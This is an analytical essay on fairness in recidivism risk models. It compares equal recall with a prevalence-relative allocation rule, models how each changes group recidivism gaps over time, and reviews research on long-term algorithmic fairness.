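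Choosing a fairer model may not let an agency avoid separate cut-offs. Rodolfa and colleagues looked for such a model in Johnson County and didn't find one. In one test period, every unadjusted model they tried had a substantial gap in recall between white and non-white people. Adjusting the list sizes closed most of the gap and changed precision by an average of 0.06 percentage points.

Another approach is to penalize unequal recall while training the model. In one experiment in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026), this cut the difference in recall between groups from 12.7 percentage points to 0.15, with almost no change in the model's weighted error. However, that experiment didn't limit how many people the model could select. When Rodolfa and colleagues trained a model with an earlier method of this type and selected the 500 people it ranked highest, recall was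 no more equal than on an ordinary list. The training had balanced recall at the model's own cut-off, and a program with 500 places has to use a much stricter one.

Rodolfa and colleagues thought equal recall reduced precision so little partly because the programs were small and partly because their models predicted outcomes about as well in one group as in another. Their data don't clearly support the point about size. In Johnson County, precision was essentially the same with and without the adjustment at every list size they tried. If short lists were the reason, the loss of precision should have grown as the lists got longer, though they may not have tried lists long enough to see this.

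Goethals and colleagues tested the idea on six public data sets, including the COMPAS data, and agreed only in part. For programs of every size, from 1% of the population up to everyone, they compared the usual list with one of the same length that equalized recall. Averaged over all sizes, equalizing recall lowered precision by only 0 to 1.4 percentage points. But in four of the six data sets the loss was greatest when the program was small, the opposite of what Rodolfa and colleagues expected. Goethals and colleagues found a negligible loss in very small programs only when many more people had the outcome than there were places and the model was good enough.

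Los Angeles seems to meet both conditions. About 4.4% of the eligible people returned and the program had room for 0.04% of those eligible, so there were more than 120 returners for every place. The people the model selected returned at 16 times the population rate. The settings in the follow-up study were less extreme, but even San José, which selected about 11% of properties, had roughly four times as many violations as places. An agency with a weaker model, or with places for nearly everyone who needs one, shouldn't assume that it will lose as little accuracy.

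COMPAS, which also concerns recidivism, had the highest average loss of the six, at 1.4 points, and the loss was greatest on short lists. The small size of the data may explain part of this. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used a version with 6,172 people. A list of 1% of them has about 60 names, so replacing one returner with a non-returner lowers precision by more than 1.5 points.

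There is better evidence that the loss in performance from equal recall depends more on how much worse the model predicts one group's outcomes than on how well it predicts overall. Goethals and colleagues added random noise to the disadvantaged group's records in an income data set, which made that group's outcomes harder to predict. The loss from equal recall rose quickly, and faster than the loss from selecting the same share of each group. When they added noise to everyone's records, the loss fell. This agrees with Bachmat and Livni Navon's theoretical result that the loss from equal recall can become extremely large when a model has much more information about one group than another.

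Other recent work is harder to apply to a program with a fixed number of places. Narla used group cut-offs in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm loans. His cut-offs equalized either selection rates or both kinds of error rate, and they could change how many people the model selected. Any loss of accuracy may therefore come partly from selecting a different number of people, which an agency with 150 places can't do. An agency can make more use of his finding that cut-offs made things worse in three of the four cases where groups were already close to equal. It should therefore measure its recall gap before trying to correct it.

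Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, report a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Their model for prioritizing rental assistance did at least 20% better than simpler methods, and they judged it fair across race and gender. Rodolfa and Ghani also worked on this project. The result suggests that an agency can sometimes have a ranking that is both more accurate and fair. But the 20% compares the model with simpler methods, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by adjusting recall.

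The only evidence on how many returners a program loses under the prevalence-relative rule is still the single Los Angeles result, 106 instead of 109. It would be a mistake to apply the reassuring figures for equal recall to this rule. Goethals and colleagues split the loss from any such adjustment into the share of people swapped and the average loss per swap. If a rule moves 30 of 150 places, and the people who gain them return at a rate of 60%, compared with 70% for those who lose them, the program reaches three fewer returners. If a rule moves 60 places at the same loss per swap, it reaches six fewer.

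The number of places the prevalence-relative rule has to move depends on how the single cut-off has already distributed them. In Los Angeles, the unadjusted list already included about as many Black people as the rule required, which may be why the rule involved no greater trade-off than equal recall. In Johnson County, the unadjusted list favored white people over Black people by 40–100%. If Black people there also returned to jail more often, the county would have to move more places to meet the prevalence-relative rule than to equalize recall.

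## What does each rule do to the recidivism gap over time?

Under the prevalence-relative rule, an agency may have to move many places between groups, which is worth doing only if the rule narrows the gap. Rodolfa and colleagues expected that it would, but did not calculate how far or how fast. The model below applies the definitions of the two rules period by period. It does not come from a published study, but readers can check it with a calculator.

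### Two groups with no newcomers

Suppose that nobody joins or leaves either group, and that returners keep returning every period until the program helps them successfully, after which they never return. Call a group's recall r. The help works for a share e of the returners the program reaches, which is its effectiveness, and e is the same in both groups. Each period therefore removes a share e × r of the group's returners:

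next prevalence = p × (1 − e × r)

In the earlier example, two groups of 10,000 people have prevalences of 6% in A and 4% in B. The program reaches 100 returners in total and the help works half the time, so it prevents 50 returns per period however the agency divides the places. It prevents 30 in A and 20 in B under equal recall, and about 35 and 15 under the prevalence-relative rule. The table shows the result after one period for these two rules and their alternatives, using the recalls calculated earlier.

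| | Prevalence, A / B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6% / 4% | 1.50 | 2.0 points |
| Equal recall | 5.70% / 3.80% | 1.50 | 1.9 points |
| Prevalence-relative | 5.65% / 3.85% | 1.47 | 1.8 points |
| Equal selection rates | 5.75% / 3.75% | 1.53 | 2.0 points |
| Single cut-off, more high scores in A | 5.60% / 3.90% | 1.44 | 1.7 points |
| Single cut-off, more high scores in B | 5.80% / 3.70% | 1.57 | 2.1 points |

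Equal recall multiplies both prevalences by the same number, 0.95, so the ratio stays at 1.5 after any number of periods. The difference shrinks only because both rates fall. If "leaving the gap in place" means leaving the difference unchanged, equal selection rates do that, preventing 25 returns in each group. Rodolfa and colleagues also warned that disparities could grow if an agency used the model with no adjustment. They do grow in the last row, but in the row above it, an unadjusted list narrows the gap faster than either recall rule.

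One period says little about the long run, because the prevalence-relative rule changes as prevalence changes. Rodolfa and colleagues tied recall to each group's "current rate" of return, so the agency has to recalculate the targets as the rates fall. Recall in each group is then c × p, where c is the same number for both groups (about 1.9 in the example, from 11.5% ÷ 6%). The returners whom the program removes are now proportional to p², and the long-run path is easiest to see if time runs continuously:

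dp/dt = −e × c × p²

It helps to turn prevalence upside down. At the start, group A has one returner for every 16.7 people, and group B has one for every 25. These numbers are 1/p, and calculus gives their rate of growth as e × c, which is the same for both groups. The distance between them therefore never changes:

1/p_B − 1/p_A = constant

Here the constant is 25 − 16.7 = 8.3. When group A's prevalence has fallen to 3%, or one returner in 33.3 people, group B's is one in 41.7, or 2.4%. Multiplying the equation by p_A shows that the ratio p_A/p_B always exceeds 1 by 8.3 times group A's prevalence, so the agency has to halve that prevalence to halve the excess.

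| Prevalence in A | B under equal recall | Ratio | B under the prevalence-relative rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 1.5 | 4% | 1.5 |
| 3% | 2% | 1.5 | 2.4% | 1.25 |
| 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.5 | 1.09% | 1.1 |
| 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.5 | 0.57% | 1.05 |

The rule narrows the ratio every period, as Rodolfa and colleagues expected, but the two rates become equal only as both approach zero. Getting the ratio down to 1.1 means preventing 80% of the returns in group A, which would leave few returns in either group. The path is the same however fast the program works, and even if c changes from year to year, as long as c is the same for both groups at any one time. Calculating in separate periods instead of continuously changes the 2.4% figure by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

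The ratio falls more slowly as the gap narrows because the rule gives group A less of an advantage. At a ratio of 1.5, a returner in A is 50% more likely to get help than one in B, but at a ratio of 1.1, only 10% more likely. An agency could instead permanently fix the recalls at 1.5 to 1, based on the original prevalences. The two rates would then meet at about 1.8%. If the agency kept this rule after that, group B would have the higher rate.

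### The price to the group with lower prevalence

Comparing the groups when A reaches 3% makes the prevalence-relative rule look slightly worse for B than it is, because A reaches 3% sooner under that rule than under equal recall. A fairer comparison runs the program under each rule until it has cut the combined number of returners in both groups from 1,000 to 500.

Under equal recall, 300 of the 500 people who return to jail in each period are in group A and 200 are in group B. Under the prevalence-relative rule, about 276 are in A and 224 are in B, a ratio of 1.23. Group A's rate falls by 54% and group B's by 44%, instead of 50% for both. Nobody in group B is worse off than they would be with no program, but about 24 people in group B return to jail in each period who would have stayed out under equal recall. Because the total is held constant, the rule narrows the gap entirely by preventing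 about 24 more returns in group A and 24 fewer in group B.

In practice, the trade is unlikely to be exactly one for one. If the model is less precise in group A, each place moved there from group B reaches fewer returners, and total recidivism falls more slowly.

### Which measure of the gap?

Over the same period, the difference falls from 2 percentage points to 1 under equal recall and to about 0.5 under the prevalence-relative rule. A city attorney who reported only the difference could truthfully say that equal recall had halved the gap.

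Health researchers face the same conflict between the ratio and the difference when they compare disease rates. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) shows that when both groups' rates are falling, the ratio falls only if the difference shrinks by a larger percentage than the lower rate does. Under equal recall, both shrink by the same percentage, so the ratio doesn't change. In the example, the difference and group B's rate both fall by 5% after one period. Under the prevalence-relative rule, the difference falls by almost 10% and B's rate by less than 4%, so the ratio falls.

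It isn't rare for the difference between two rates and their ratio to move in opposite directions. By Moonesinghe and Beckles's formula, this happens one time in six if the rates start at a ratio of 1.5 and both fall by random amounts. The chance approaches one in two as the lower starting rate becomes tiny compared with the higher. It happened with American infant mortality between 1950 and 1988. The difference between Black and white infants fell from 17.1 deaths per 1,000 births to 9.1, while the ratio rose from about 1.6 to 2.1.

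In the justice system, too, the difference between two groups' rates has shrunk while the ratio has grown. According to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Youth Incarceration in the United States* (2025), the number of young people in confinement per 100,000 fell from 968 to 293 among Black youth and from 201 to 52 among white youth between 1997 and 2023. The difference fell from 767 to 241, but the ratio rose from 4.8 to 5.6 because the Black rate fell by 70%, slightly less than the 74% fall in the white rate. The Sentencing Project's *Black Disparities in Youth Incarceration* (2025) reports that the 2023 ratio was the highest since these records began in 1997. Over the last ten years of data, the ratio rose by more than 10% in 23 states and fell by at least 10% in only six.

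These figures count young people in custody, so they can't test either recall rule, but they do suggest what to expect when help reaches the better-off group a little more often. Michigan Public's *Racial disparities in youth incarceration are the widest they've been in decades* (2025) quotes Perry Moriearty, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, as saying that disparities often go up when incarceration falls overall. In the same report, Josh Rovner of the Sentencing Project says that "off ramps" from the system, such as diversion programs, are much more available to white youth than to Black youth in similar situations. In the model, this is higher recall for the group with lower prevalence, and it would raise the ratio even if each off-ramp worked equally well for everyone who took it.

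The ratio is the right measure for testing the claim that the rule leads to equal rates because, as Moonesinghe and Beckles prove, two falling rates can meet only if their ratio falls. The difference better shows how many people a change affects. In 2014, for example, California voters passed Proposition 47, which turned some drug and property felonies into misdemeanors. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2018) described a study of felony drug arrests in which the ratio between Black and white arrest rates rose slightly after the law while the difference fell significantly. The study's author considered the difference more important for understanding the law's effect on the population.

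A ratio can also be very large just because one rate is close to zero. In New Jersey, 241 of every 100,000 Black youth were in placement in 2023, compared with 6 of every 100,000 white youth, a ratio of 40. Nebraska's ratio was 17, but its rates were 1,029 and 60, so the difference between them was about four times New Jersey's. If an agency reports both rates, readers can calculate either the ratio or the difference.

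### When new people keep arriving

The analysis so far assumes a fixed set of people whom the program gradually helps out of the justice system for good. No real program is like this. In Los Angeles, anyone who collects a second misdemeanor case or jail booking joins the population that the model ranks. Some people who have been doing well relapse. Whatever made returning more common in group A, whether poverty, addiction, a lack of housing or heavier policing, is also still there.

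A background rate b can stand for all of this. It is the prevalence a group would settle at if there were no program. Suppose that in each period newcomers with prevalence b replace a share s of the group. Then:

dp/dt = s × (b − p) − e × r × p

The first term raises prevalence back towards b, and the second is the program's effect. Prevalence stops changing when the two cancel out.

With equal recall, each group's recidivism rate settles at p = b × s ÷ (s + e × r). Only b differs between the groups, so the long-run ratio of their rates is b_A/b_B whatever the program does. If newcomers replace a fifth of each group per period, and recall is 10% and effectiveness 50% as before, the rates settle at 4.8% and 3.2%. Both are a fifth below the background rates, and their ratio is still 1.5. But if the background rates are equal and the present gap is left over from a past injustice that has ended,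 the gap fades under equal recall too. The argument for favoring group A is then that it closes the gap sooner.

Under the prevalence-relative rule, the program's effect depends on p², and the resting point satisfies

b = p + k × p², where k = e × c ÷ s

Let R denote the long-run ratio of group A's prevalence to group B's. Dividing group A's version of this equation by group B's shows that b_A/b_B is a weighted average of R and R², so R is smaller than b_A/b_B and R² is larger. The rule therefore lowers the ratio, but never below the square root of the ratio between the background rates. If the background rates have a ratio of 1.5, the prevalence ratio can't fall below about 1.22.

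Most programs would stop well above the floor. The next table keeps effectiveness at 0.5 and c at 1.92, with background rates of 6% and 4%.

| Share of each group replaced per period | Long-run prevalence, A / B | Long-run ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | approaches 0% / 0% | approaches 1 |
| 1% | 2.03% / 1.58% | 1.28 |
| 5% | 3.56% / 2.65% | 1.34 |
| 20% | 4.86% / 3.43% | 1.42 |

If a fifth of each group is replaced per period, the ratio gets most of the way to 1.42 within ten periods and then levels off. Even if only 1% is replaced, the ratio stops at 1.28. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has published an estimate of s for Los Angeles, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact value.

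Holding c fixed also means that the program reaches fewer people as returns become rarer. If it kept reaching 100 returners per period, the ratio in the last row would be 1.39. If newcomers replaced a fifth of each group per period, the prevalences would still settle at 1% and 0.8%, a ratio of 1.25, even if the program reached every returner in group A and its help always worked.

The rule puts equality out of reach. If the two prevalences became equal, the rule would require equal recall, and the prevalences would then diverge again because the groups' background rates differ. Under the last row's conditions, keeping both groups at 3% would take a recall of 40% in A and 13% in B. The agency would have to keep giving returners in A three times the chance of help even though the two groups' records looked the same, which would be hard to explain to anyone in group B. Chance can also pull groups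 apart. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), a theoretical study of repeated selection, finds that groups can drift apart again after reaching parity, even under fair selection rules.

Equal effectiveness, the only condition Rodolfa and colleagues named, is therefore not enough. Equal rates above zero would also require equal background rates, or a rule that keeps favoring group A after the gap closes.

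Changing a background rate differs from helping individuals. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished two ways to prevent disease. One is to find and protect the people at highest risk, and the other is to control the causes that determine the rate of disease in the whole population. Rose thought the two don't usually compete, but that controlling the causes of the population's rate should come first. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper, gives the example of villages with dirty water. Comparing children within a village might lead to advice about boiling water, while comparing villages might lead to building a clean water supply.

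A risk model compares people within a city, so an agency that uses one is working on the first kind of prevention. Housing, drug treatment for anyone who wants it, and changes to policing or the law are closer to the second kind, which changes conditions for everyone. For example, Proposition 47 changed the law without requiring anyone to be ranked by risk. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Proposition 47's Impact on Racial Disparity in Criminal Justice Outcomes* estimates that it narrowed the gap between African American and white arrest rates by about 5.9%. Part of a change like this may be in what the police record rather than in what people do.

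### How long would it take in Los Angeles?

Even without newcomers, a small program narrows the gap very slowly. The 228-plan version of the Los Angeles program has a recall of 1.04% for Black people and 0.66% for white people, which implies a starting recidivism ratio of about 1.58.

Halving the ratio's excess over 1, from 0.58 to 0.29, requires halving the higher prevalence. With c held fixed, this takes 1 ÷ (e × r_A) periods, where r_A is the starting recall in the group with higher prevalence. If every plan works permanently and no new people arrive, that is 1 ÷ 0.0104, or about 96 half-years (48 years). In the first half-year, the ratio would fall from 1.576 to 1.570. If plans worked for only one returner in four, halving the excess would take about 385 half-years, or nearly two centuries. The 150-plan version would take longer still, because its recalls are lower.

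Holding c fixed slightly understates the program's effect, since 228 plans would cover a growing share of returners as their number fell. But even if the office kept up 228 plans every half-year, every plan went to a returner, and every plan worked permanently, it would take about 40 half-years to halve the number of returners from the 18,374 in the first half of 2017.

New arrivals matter more than any of these assumptions. If new arrivals replaced a fifth of each group every half-year, perfect plans with the same c would lower the ratio from 1.58 to 1.55 and no further.

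Rose's work explains why such an accurate list has so little effect. *Combating Disease Mongering* summarizes his argument that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. In Los Angeles, an extreme example, 109 of the 150 people with the highest scores returned, but so did 18,265 other people, and no list of a few hundred names could have included many of them.

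The Los Angeles design adds a delay, because a plan that staff use on a person's next case cannot prevent that case. If the model selects a man in January and the police book him in April, he counts towards prevalence for the first half of the year whether or not the plan works, so the plan can lower the count only from the second half. Outreach like Johnson County's, which contacts people before they return, can lower it in the first half.

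A six-month delay makes almost no difference to a process that takes decades, but it has a larger effect on e, the effectiveness in the model. A plan used in April helps only if the man would otherwise have come back again, and some people return once and then stop on their own. If 60% of the returners on the list would have had another case in the following half-year, and the help works for half of those, it prevents 30 further returns for every 100 plans used. Effectiveness is then 0.3 rather than 0.5. It could also differ between groups that respond equally well to the services, if returners in one group are more likely to keep coming back.

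## Do published models of fairness over time agree?

Several published models follow groups over time under equal recall, usually called "equal opportunity", and their results seem to conflict. Equal recall narrows the gap between groups in some models and widens it in others, and in one it is a by-product of keeping crime low. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how being selected affects a person. None of the models describes a small program that helps people who are likely to return to jail, so an agency has to work out how each result applies to such a program before relying on it.

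### When being selected can do harm

For a borrower, a loan is a gamble. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank that sets a credit-score cut-off for each of two groups. Borrowers who repay gain points and those who default lose points, while people the bank turns down keep the same score on average. For each borrower:

expected change in score = gain × chance of repaying − loss × chance of defaulting

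When they tested the model on American credit scores from 2003, they assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying then gains 30 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 15. Borrowers break even at a two-thirds chance of repaying. The bank's break-even point is higher, because a default costs it the money it lent and a repaid loan earns only interest. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying.

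A bank that cares only about profit therefore never lowers a group's average score, but it turns away people with a 67–80% chance of repaying, whom a loan would help on average. Equal opportunity helps the worse-off group if it lowers that group's cut-off into this range. If the cut-off goes much lower, defaults first cancel out the gains, leaving the average score unchanged, and then outweigh them, so the score falls. This risk is greatest when the worse-off group is small, because the bank earns most of its profit from the larger group. It therefore barely changes the larger group's cut-off and lowers the smaller group's until both groups have equal recall.

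Equal opportunity can also hurt the worse-off group by reducing the number of loans it receives. This happens when the bank already lends to a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other, and equalizes recall partly by turning some of them away.

In the credit-score test, equal opportunity never lowered Black borrowers' average score. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal opportunity had about the same effect on their scores as maximizing profit, while equal selection rates lowered their average.

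Lending too freely can harm a group because borrowers may default. A supportive program has no equivalent harm if help never makes a person more likely to return, because reaching more people in a group then can't raise its recidivism. Selecting fewer people from a group can do harm in both settings. With 150 places in Los Angeles, for example, equal recall selected fewer Black people than the single cut-off did. Capacity also differs, since the bank in the model can make as many loans as it likes, while an agency with a fixed number of places can add one for group A only by taking one from group B.

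A later lending simulation seems less favorable to equal opportunity, but it measured unfairness by how far the groups' approval rates drifted apart, which equal opportunity doesn't try to control. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) ran the model under 768 combinations of settings. The choice between a profit-maximizing lender and an equal-opportunity lender explained 77% of the variation in long-run unfairness by this measure, and the profit-maximizing lender was fairer. The simulation was also built partly on the work of Liu and colleagues and wasn't checked against real outcomes, so it adds little independent evidence about gaps in people's lives.

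### From repaying loans to returning to jail

Liu and colleagues model only one round of loans. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, follow two groups until the share of qualified people in each group settles. Each person in their model is either qualified (able to repay a loan, for instance) or unqualified, and the lender sees only an imperfect score. A person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now, whether the lender accepts them, and which group they belong to. A group's share settles when as many people become qualified as stop being qualified.

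Their main result assumes that a score is equally good evidence in both groups, but that the groups respond differently to being accepted or refused. Equal opportunity leaves a smaller long-run gap than maximizing profit does if acceptance gives people a "leg-up", making them more likely to be qualified later, and a larger gap if acceptance reduces their motivation. Either way, the worse-off group stays behind.

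This happens because a lender that judges people by their probability of repaying requires a higher score from the group with the lower repayment rate. Under equal opportunity, the lender must require the same score from both groups, so it accepts more people from the worse-off group and fewer from the other. Whether that narrows the gap depends on whether being accepted helps people.

In the models, equal recall leaves a larger recidivism gap than a single cut-off when the program offers a service plan. The program selects people for a bad outcome, so the "qualified" people are the returners, and help that works makes them less likely to be "qualified" next time. Mathematically, this is the case in which acceptance reduces motivation, even though the plan helps people.

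The two-group example shows why. Suppose one kind of record is 20 times as common among returners as among non-returners. Someone with that record has a 56% chance of returning in group A, where prevalence is 6%, and a 45% chance in group B, where it is 4%. A single cut-off at 50% selects only the person in group A. Equal recall treats the two alike, which moves places from A to B.

The theorem doesn't contradict Rodolfa and colleagues' claim that equal recall leaves the gap in place, because they considered what happens to an existing gap, while the theorem compares equal recall with a single cut-off. The theorem also requires records to be equally informative in both groups, but they apparently weren't for Hispanic people in Los Angeles.

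Zhang and colleagues also switch to a bad outcome in a simulation based on the COMPAS data, where selection means jail and the rate they track is recidivism. They didn't test equal recall in that simulation. When they assumed that jail made people less likely to reoffend, the recidivism rate never settled in 29% of the settings they tried. This is probably because a high rate sends more people to jail, which lowers the rate, so fewer people go to jail and the rate rises again. A program with 150 places is unlikely to cause such swings, because it selects the same number of people whatever the rate is.

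### Gaps that last under equal recall

Equal recall can leave a permanent gap even between groups that respond to selection in the same way. In *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) imagine an institution, such as a college, that has room for every qualified applicant and can identify them all without error. With no rule imposed, it accepts every qualified applicant and nobody else, so recall is 100% in both groups.

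Each group's next qualification rate depends only on its current rate, and the formula is the same for both groups. The groups converge if the formula has a single equilibrium, but they may not if it has several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's rate moves to 70% if it starts above 50%, and to 20% if it starts below. Groups that start at 60% and 40% will end up 50 points apart.

Something similar could happen with recidivism if a high rate sustained itself, for example because people leave jail for neighborhoods where many others are going in and out. In the previous section's model, a gap left by a past injustice fades under equal recall once background rates are equal, but it might never fade if high rates sustained themselves.

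Mouzannar and colleagues test equal selection rates as a remedy. If the institution equalizes the rates by turning away some qualified people from the better-off group, the groups converge under fairly mild assumptions, but the population ends up at most as qualified as it would have been without the rule. If it instead accepts some unqualified people from the worse-off group, the groups may not converge, but if they do, the population is at least as qualified as it would have been without the rule. Which method is better for the institution depends on the sizes of the groups and how much it loses by accepting someone unqualified.

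When the institution turns qualified people away, it sets the better-off group's recall with a ratio of prevalences:

recall in the better-off group = the other group's qualification rate ÷ its own

This formula is the closest any of these models comes to the prevalence-relative rule, but it inverts the ratio, so recall is lower where qualified people are more common. An agency that used it for returners would get equal selection rates, which favor returners in the group with less recidivism.

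Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, arrive at equal recall while trying to minimize crime. In their model, people decide whether to offend by comparing what they would gain with their legal opportunities and the risk of punishment. A court deters them only to the extent that offending makes a conviction more likely:

deterrent = share of offenders convicted − share of innocent people convicted

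If the court convicts 80% of offenders and 10% of innocent people, the deterrent is the difference, 0.7. A person then offends only if crime is better than their legal alternatives by more than 70% of the harm punishment would do them. The deterrent is largest when the court convicts whenever the evidence is more typical of offenders than of innocent people. If guilt and innocence produce the same kinds of evidence in both groups, the best cut-off is the same for both, and so are recall and the false positive rate. Using a group's crime rate as extra evidence of guilt would weaken the deterrent, because no individual can control that rate.

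Crime rates still differ under this policy if one group has worse legal opportunities. This conclusion also fits a supportive program, since equal recall doesn't remove the differences in circumstances that make recidivism rates differ. The deterrence argument doesn't apply, because a service plan isn't a punishment. If people knew that returning brought help, they might even have slightly more reason to return.

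If decisions can change behavior, a decision-maker could also try to make prevalence equal across groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that equal prevalence would remove the conflict Chouldechova identified between equal precision and equal error rates, which arises only when prevalence differs.

### Aiming at the gap itself

To shrink the gap, an agency could set a target and choose whatever selection meets it. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) study a lender that must keep the difference between two groups' average credit scores below a limit. Meeting the limit in a single round can cost the lender nearly all its profit, even when the groups' scores are almost identical.

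Narrowing the gap can cost the lender very little over many rounds. The lender does best by lending to everyone, in either group, whose score a loan is expected to raise, including people on whom it loses money at first. Their scores climb towards the maximum, where the lender earns the most from them. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than maximizing profit in each round, and more than two policies that limited the gap directly.

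The gap closes because scores have a ceiling that people in both groups eventually reach, not because the policy favors the lower-scoring group. Without newcomers, the prevalence-relative rule brings recidivism rates together in much the same way, as both fall towards zero. But Jabbari and Wang set no limit on the number of loans and acknowledge that their model leaves out scarce resources. An agency with 150 places can't invest in everyone who would benefit.

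Liu and colleagues also suggest raising the worse-off group's average score as much as possible without losing more than a set amount of profit. This target also works badly when the number of places is fixed. If precision and effectiveness are the same in both groups, moving a place from B to A doesn't change the total number of returns the program prevents, so the agency would give every place to group A. To avoid this, it would need to guarantee group B a minimum number of places.

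Any such target requires good data on outcomes. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes some methods that estimate the delayed effects of decisions from data and then reward the algorithm for good effects. The algorithm in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) lets the user set a limit on long-term harm and a maximum probability of exceeding it. It can find a fair model, if one exists, only with enough data, and a program with 150 clients may have too little.

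Some outcomes are also missing, since a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a bank that measures equal opportunity only among people it accepted will always find a gap of zero, because recall among accepted people is 100% by definition. They fill in the missing outcomes with predictions and correct for the likely error. In partly synthetic tests, their method did about as well as one given every outcome.

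A supportive program has the opposite problem, because the agency can't observe whether the people it helped would have returned without help. If it selects 1% of a group and its predictions for them are 10 percentage points too high, its estimate of the group's prevalence is off by only 0.1 points. The error in recall can be much larger, because the numerator of recall includes only people the agency selected. If 50 of 100 selected people would have returned without help and the model predicts 60, the agency overestimates the number of returners it reached by a fifth.

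No published model appears to test the prevalence-relative rule, over one period or many. The rule is a fixed formula. The agency updates the prevalences, but the formula, unlike a target, takes no account of whether the gap is closing. In the earlier example, suppose newcomers replace a fifth of each group per period and the program always reaches 100 returners. The prevalence-relative rule eventually reaches about 66 in group A and 34 in group B, with a recidivism ratio of 1.39. Keeping the two recidivism rates equal would require reaching about 90 in A and 10 in B. Compared with equal recall, about 75 more people in group B would then return each period, and about 75 fewer in group A.

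A target also requires the agency to send more help to group A, or improve it, if the help turns out to work less well there and the gap stays too wide. An agency using the formula would keep dividing places the same way. But a target is only useful if the program is large enough to affect the gap. With a program as small as the one in Los Angeles, an agency that moved places whenever the gap changed would mostly be reacting to chance.

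Equal crime rates can also mean more crime overall. In an extension of their model, Jung and colleagues consider police who want as many successful searches as possible. The police search the group with more crime more heavily until the two crime rates are equal. Under some assumptions about how people respond, this way of dividing the searches leads to at least as much total crime as any other. An agency that sets a target for the gap should therefore also set one for the total number of returns.

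## What if the intervention does not work equally well for everyone?

An agency can divide its places exactly as its rule requires and still widen the gap between groups if the help works better for one group than for the other. In his 2020 testimony to Congress, Ghani described a model that identifies people at risk of diabetes for preventive treatment. If the treatment works much better for people with a certain genetic background, he warned, the gap in diabetes rates could widen even though the model is unbiased. Rodolfa and colleagues limited their claim about long-run gaps to help that is "equally effective across individuals". An agency could read that phrase in at least three ways, which lead to different conclusions about recall.

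### Meanings of "equally effective"

Suppose one person on the list has an 80% chance of returning and another has a 40% chance. Help might halve both risks, to 40% and 20%, or lower both by 20 percentage points, to 60% and 20%. In either case, an agency could reasonably say the help was equally effective for both people.

If the intervention cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, the number of returns it prevents in a group depends on how many of the group's would-be returners the program reaches, so recall measures the group's benefit. If it lowers everyone's risk by the same number of percentage points, the number of returns it prevents depends on how many people the program selects, whatever their risk, so the group's benefit depends on its selection rate.

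Group A and group B each have 10,000 people, with prevalences of 6% and 4%. The program selects 50 people from each group, including 30 returners in A and 20 in B, so the groups have equal recall (5%) and equal selection rates (0.5%). If help halves everyone's risk, it prevents 15 returns in A and 10 in B, and the recidivism ratio stays at 1.5. If help instead lowers everyone's risk by 25 points, it prevents an average of 12.5 returns in each group, so the difference in recidivism rates stays at 2 points but the ratio rises to 1.52. The total prevented is 25 either way. Recall and the selection rate imply the same division of the benefit between groups only if precision is equal, and here it is 60% in A and 40% in B.

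The same conflict arises outside recidivism. In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) study how to divide different services among people in need. In one simulation, moving from the worst service to the best raised the average outcome from 0.2 to 0.4 in one group and from 0.4 to 0.63 in the other. The better-off group had the larger absolute gain, but the worse-off group had the larger proportional gain because its outcome doubled. They prove, in a simplified model, that two groups with different starting points can't have equal absolute gains and equal proportional gains unless neither group gains anything.

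An agency might also mean that the average effect is the same in each group. Evaluations often report this average, but it is weak evidence of the effect on the few people at the top of a group's list. Help could prevent 40% of returns in both groups overall but only 20% among the highest-risk people in A, perhaps because many of them have already been through the same services without success. The calculations about recall and gaps require help to be equally effective for the returners the program selects from each group.

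### How much worse can the help work in group A?

Let e_A and e_B be the effectiveness of the help among selected returners in each group. The program removes a share e × r of a group's returners per period, where r is recall, so the ratio narrows only if that share is larger in A, the group with higher prevalence:

e_A × r_A > e_B × r_B

Under equal recall, the recalls cancel out, so the ratio narrows only if the help works better in A than in B. Under the prevalence-relative rule, r_A ÷ r_B equals p_A ÷ p_B, so the ratio narrows as long as e_A ÷ e_B is above p_B ÷ p_A.

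The difference narrows when A's prevalence falls by more points than B's, that is, when e_A × r_A × p_A > e_B × r_B × p_B. This condition is easier to meet because the same proportional cut removes more points from a higher rate.

| | Ratio narrows if e_A ÷ e_B is above | Difference narrows if e_A ÷ e_B is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal recall | 1 | p_B ÷ p_A |
| Prevalence-relative | p_B ÷ p_A | (p_B ÷ p_A)² |

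The recall targets of 1.04% for Black people and 0.66% for white people in Los Angeles imply that p_B ÷ p_A is about 0.63. The prevalence-relative rule would narrow the ratio if plans worked more than 63% as well for Black people as for white people, and the difference if they worked more than 40% as well. Under equal recall, the ratio would grow if plans worked even slightly less well for Black people.

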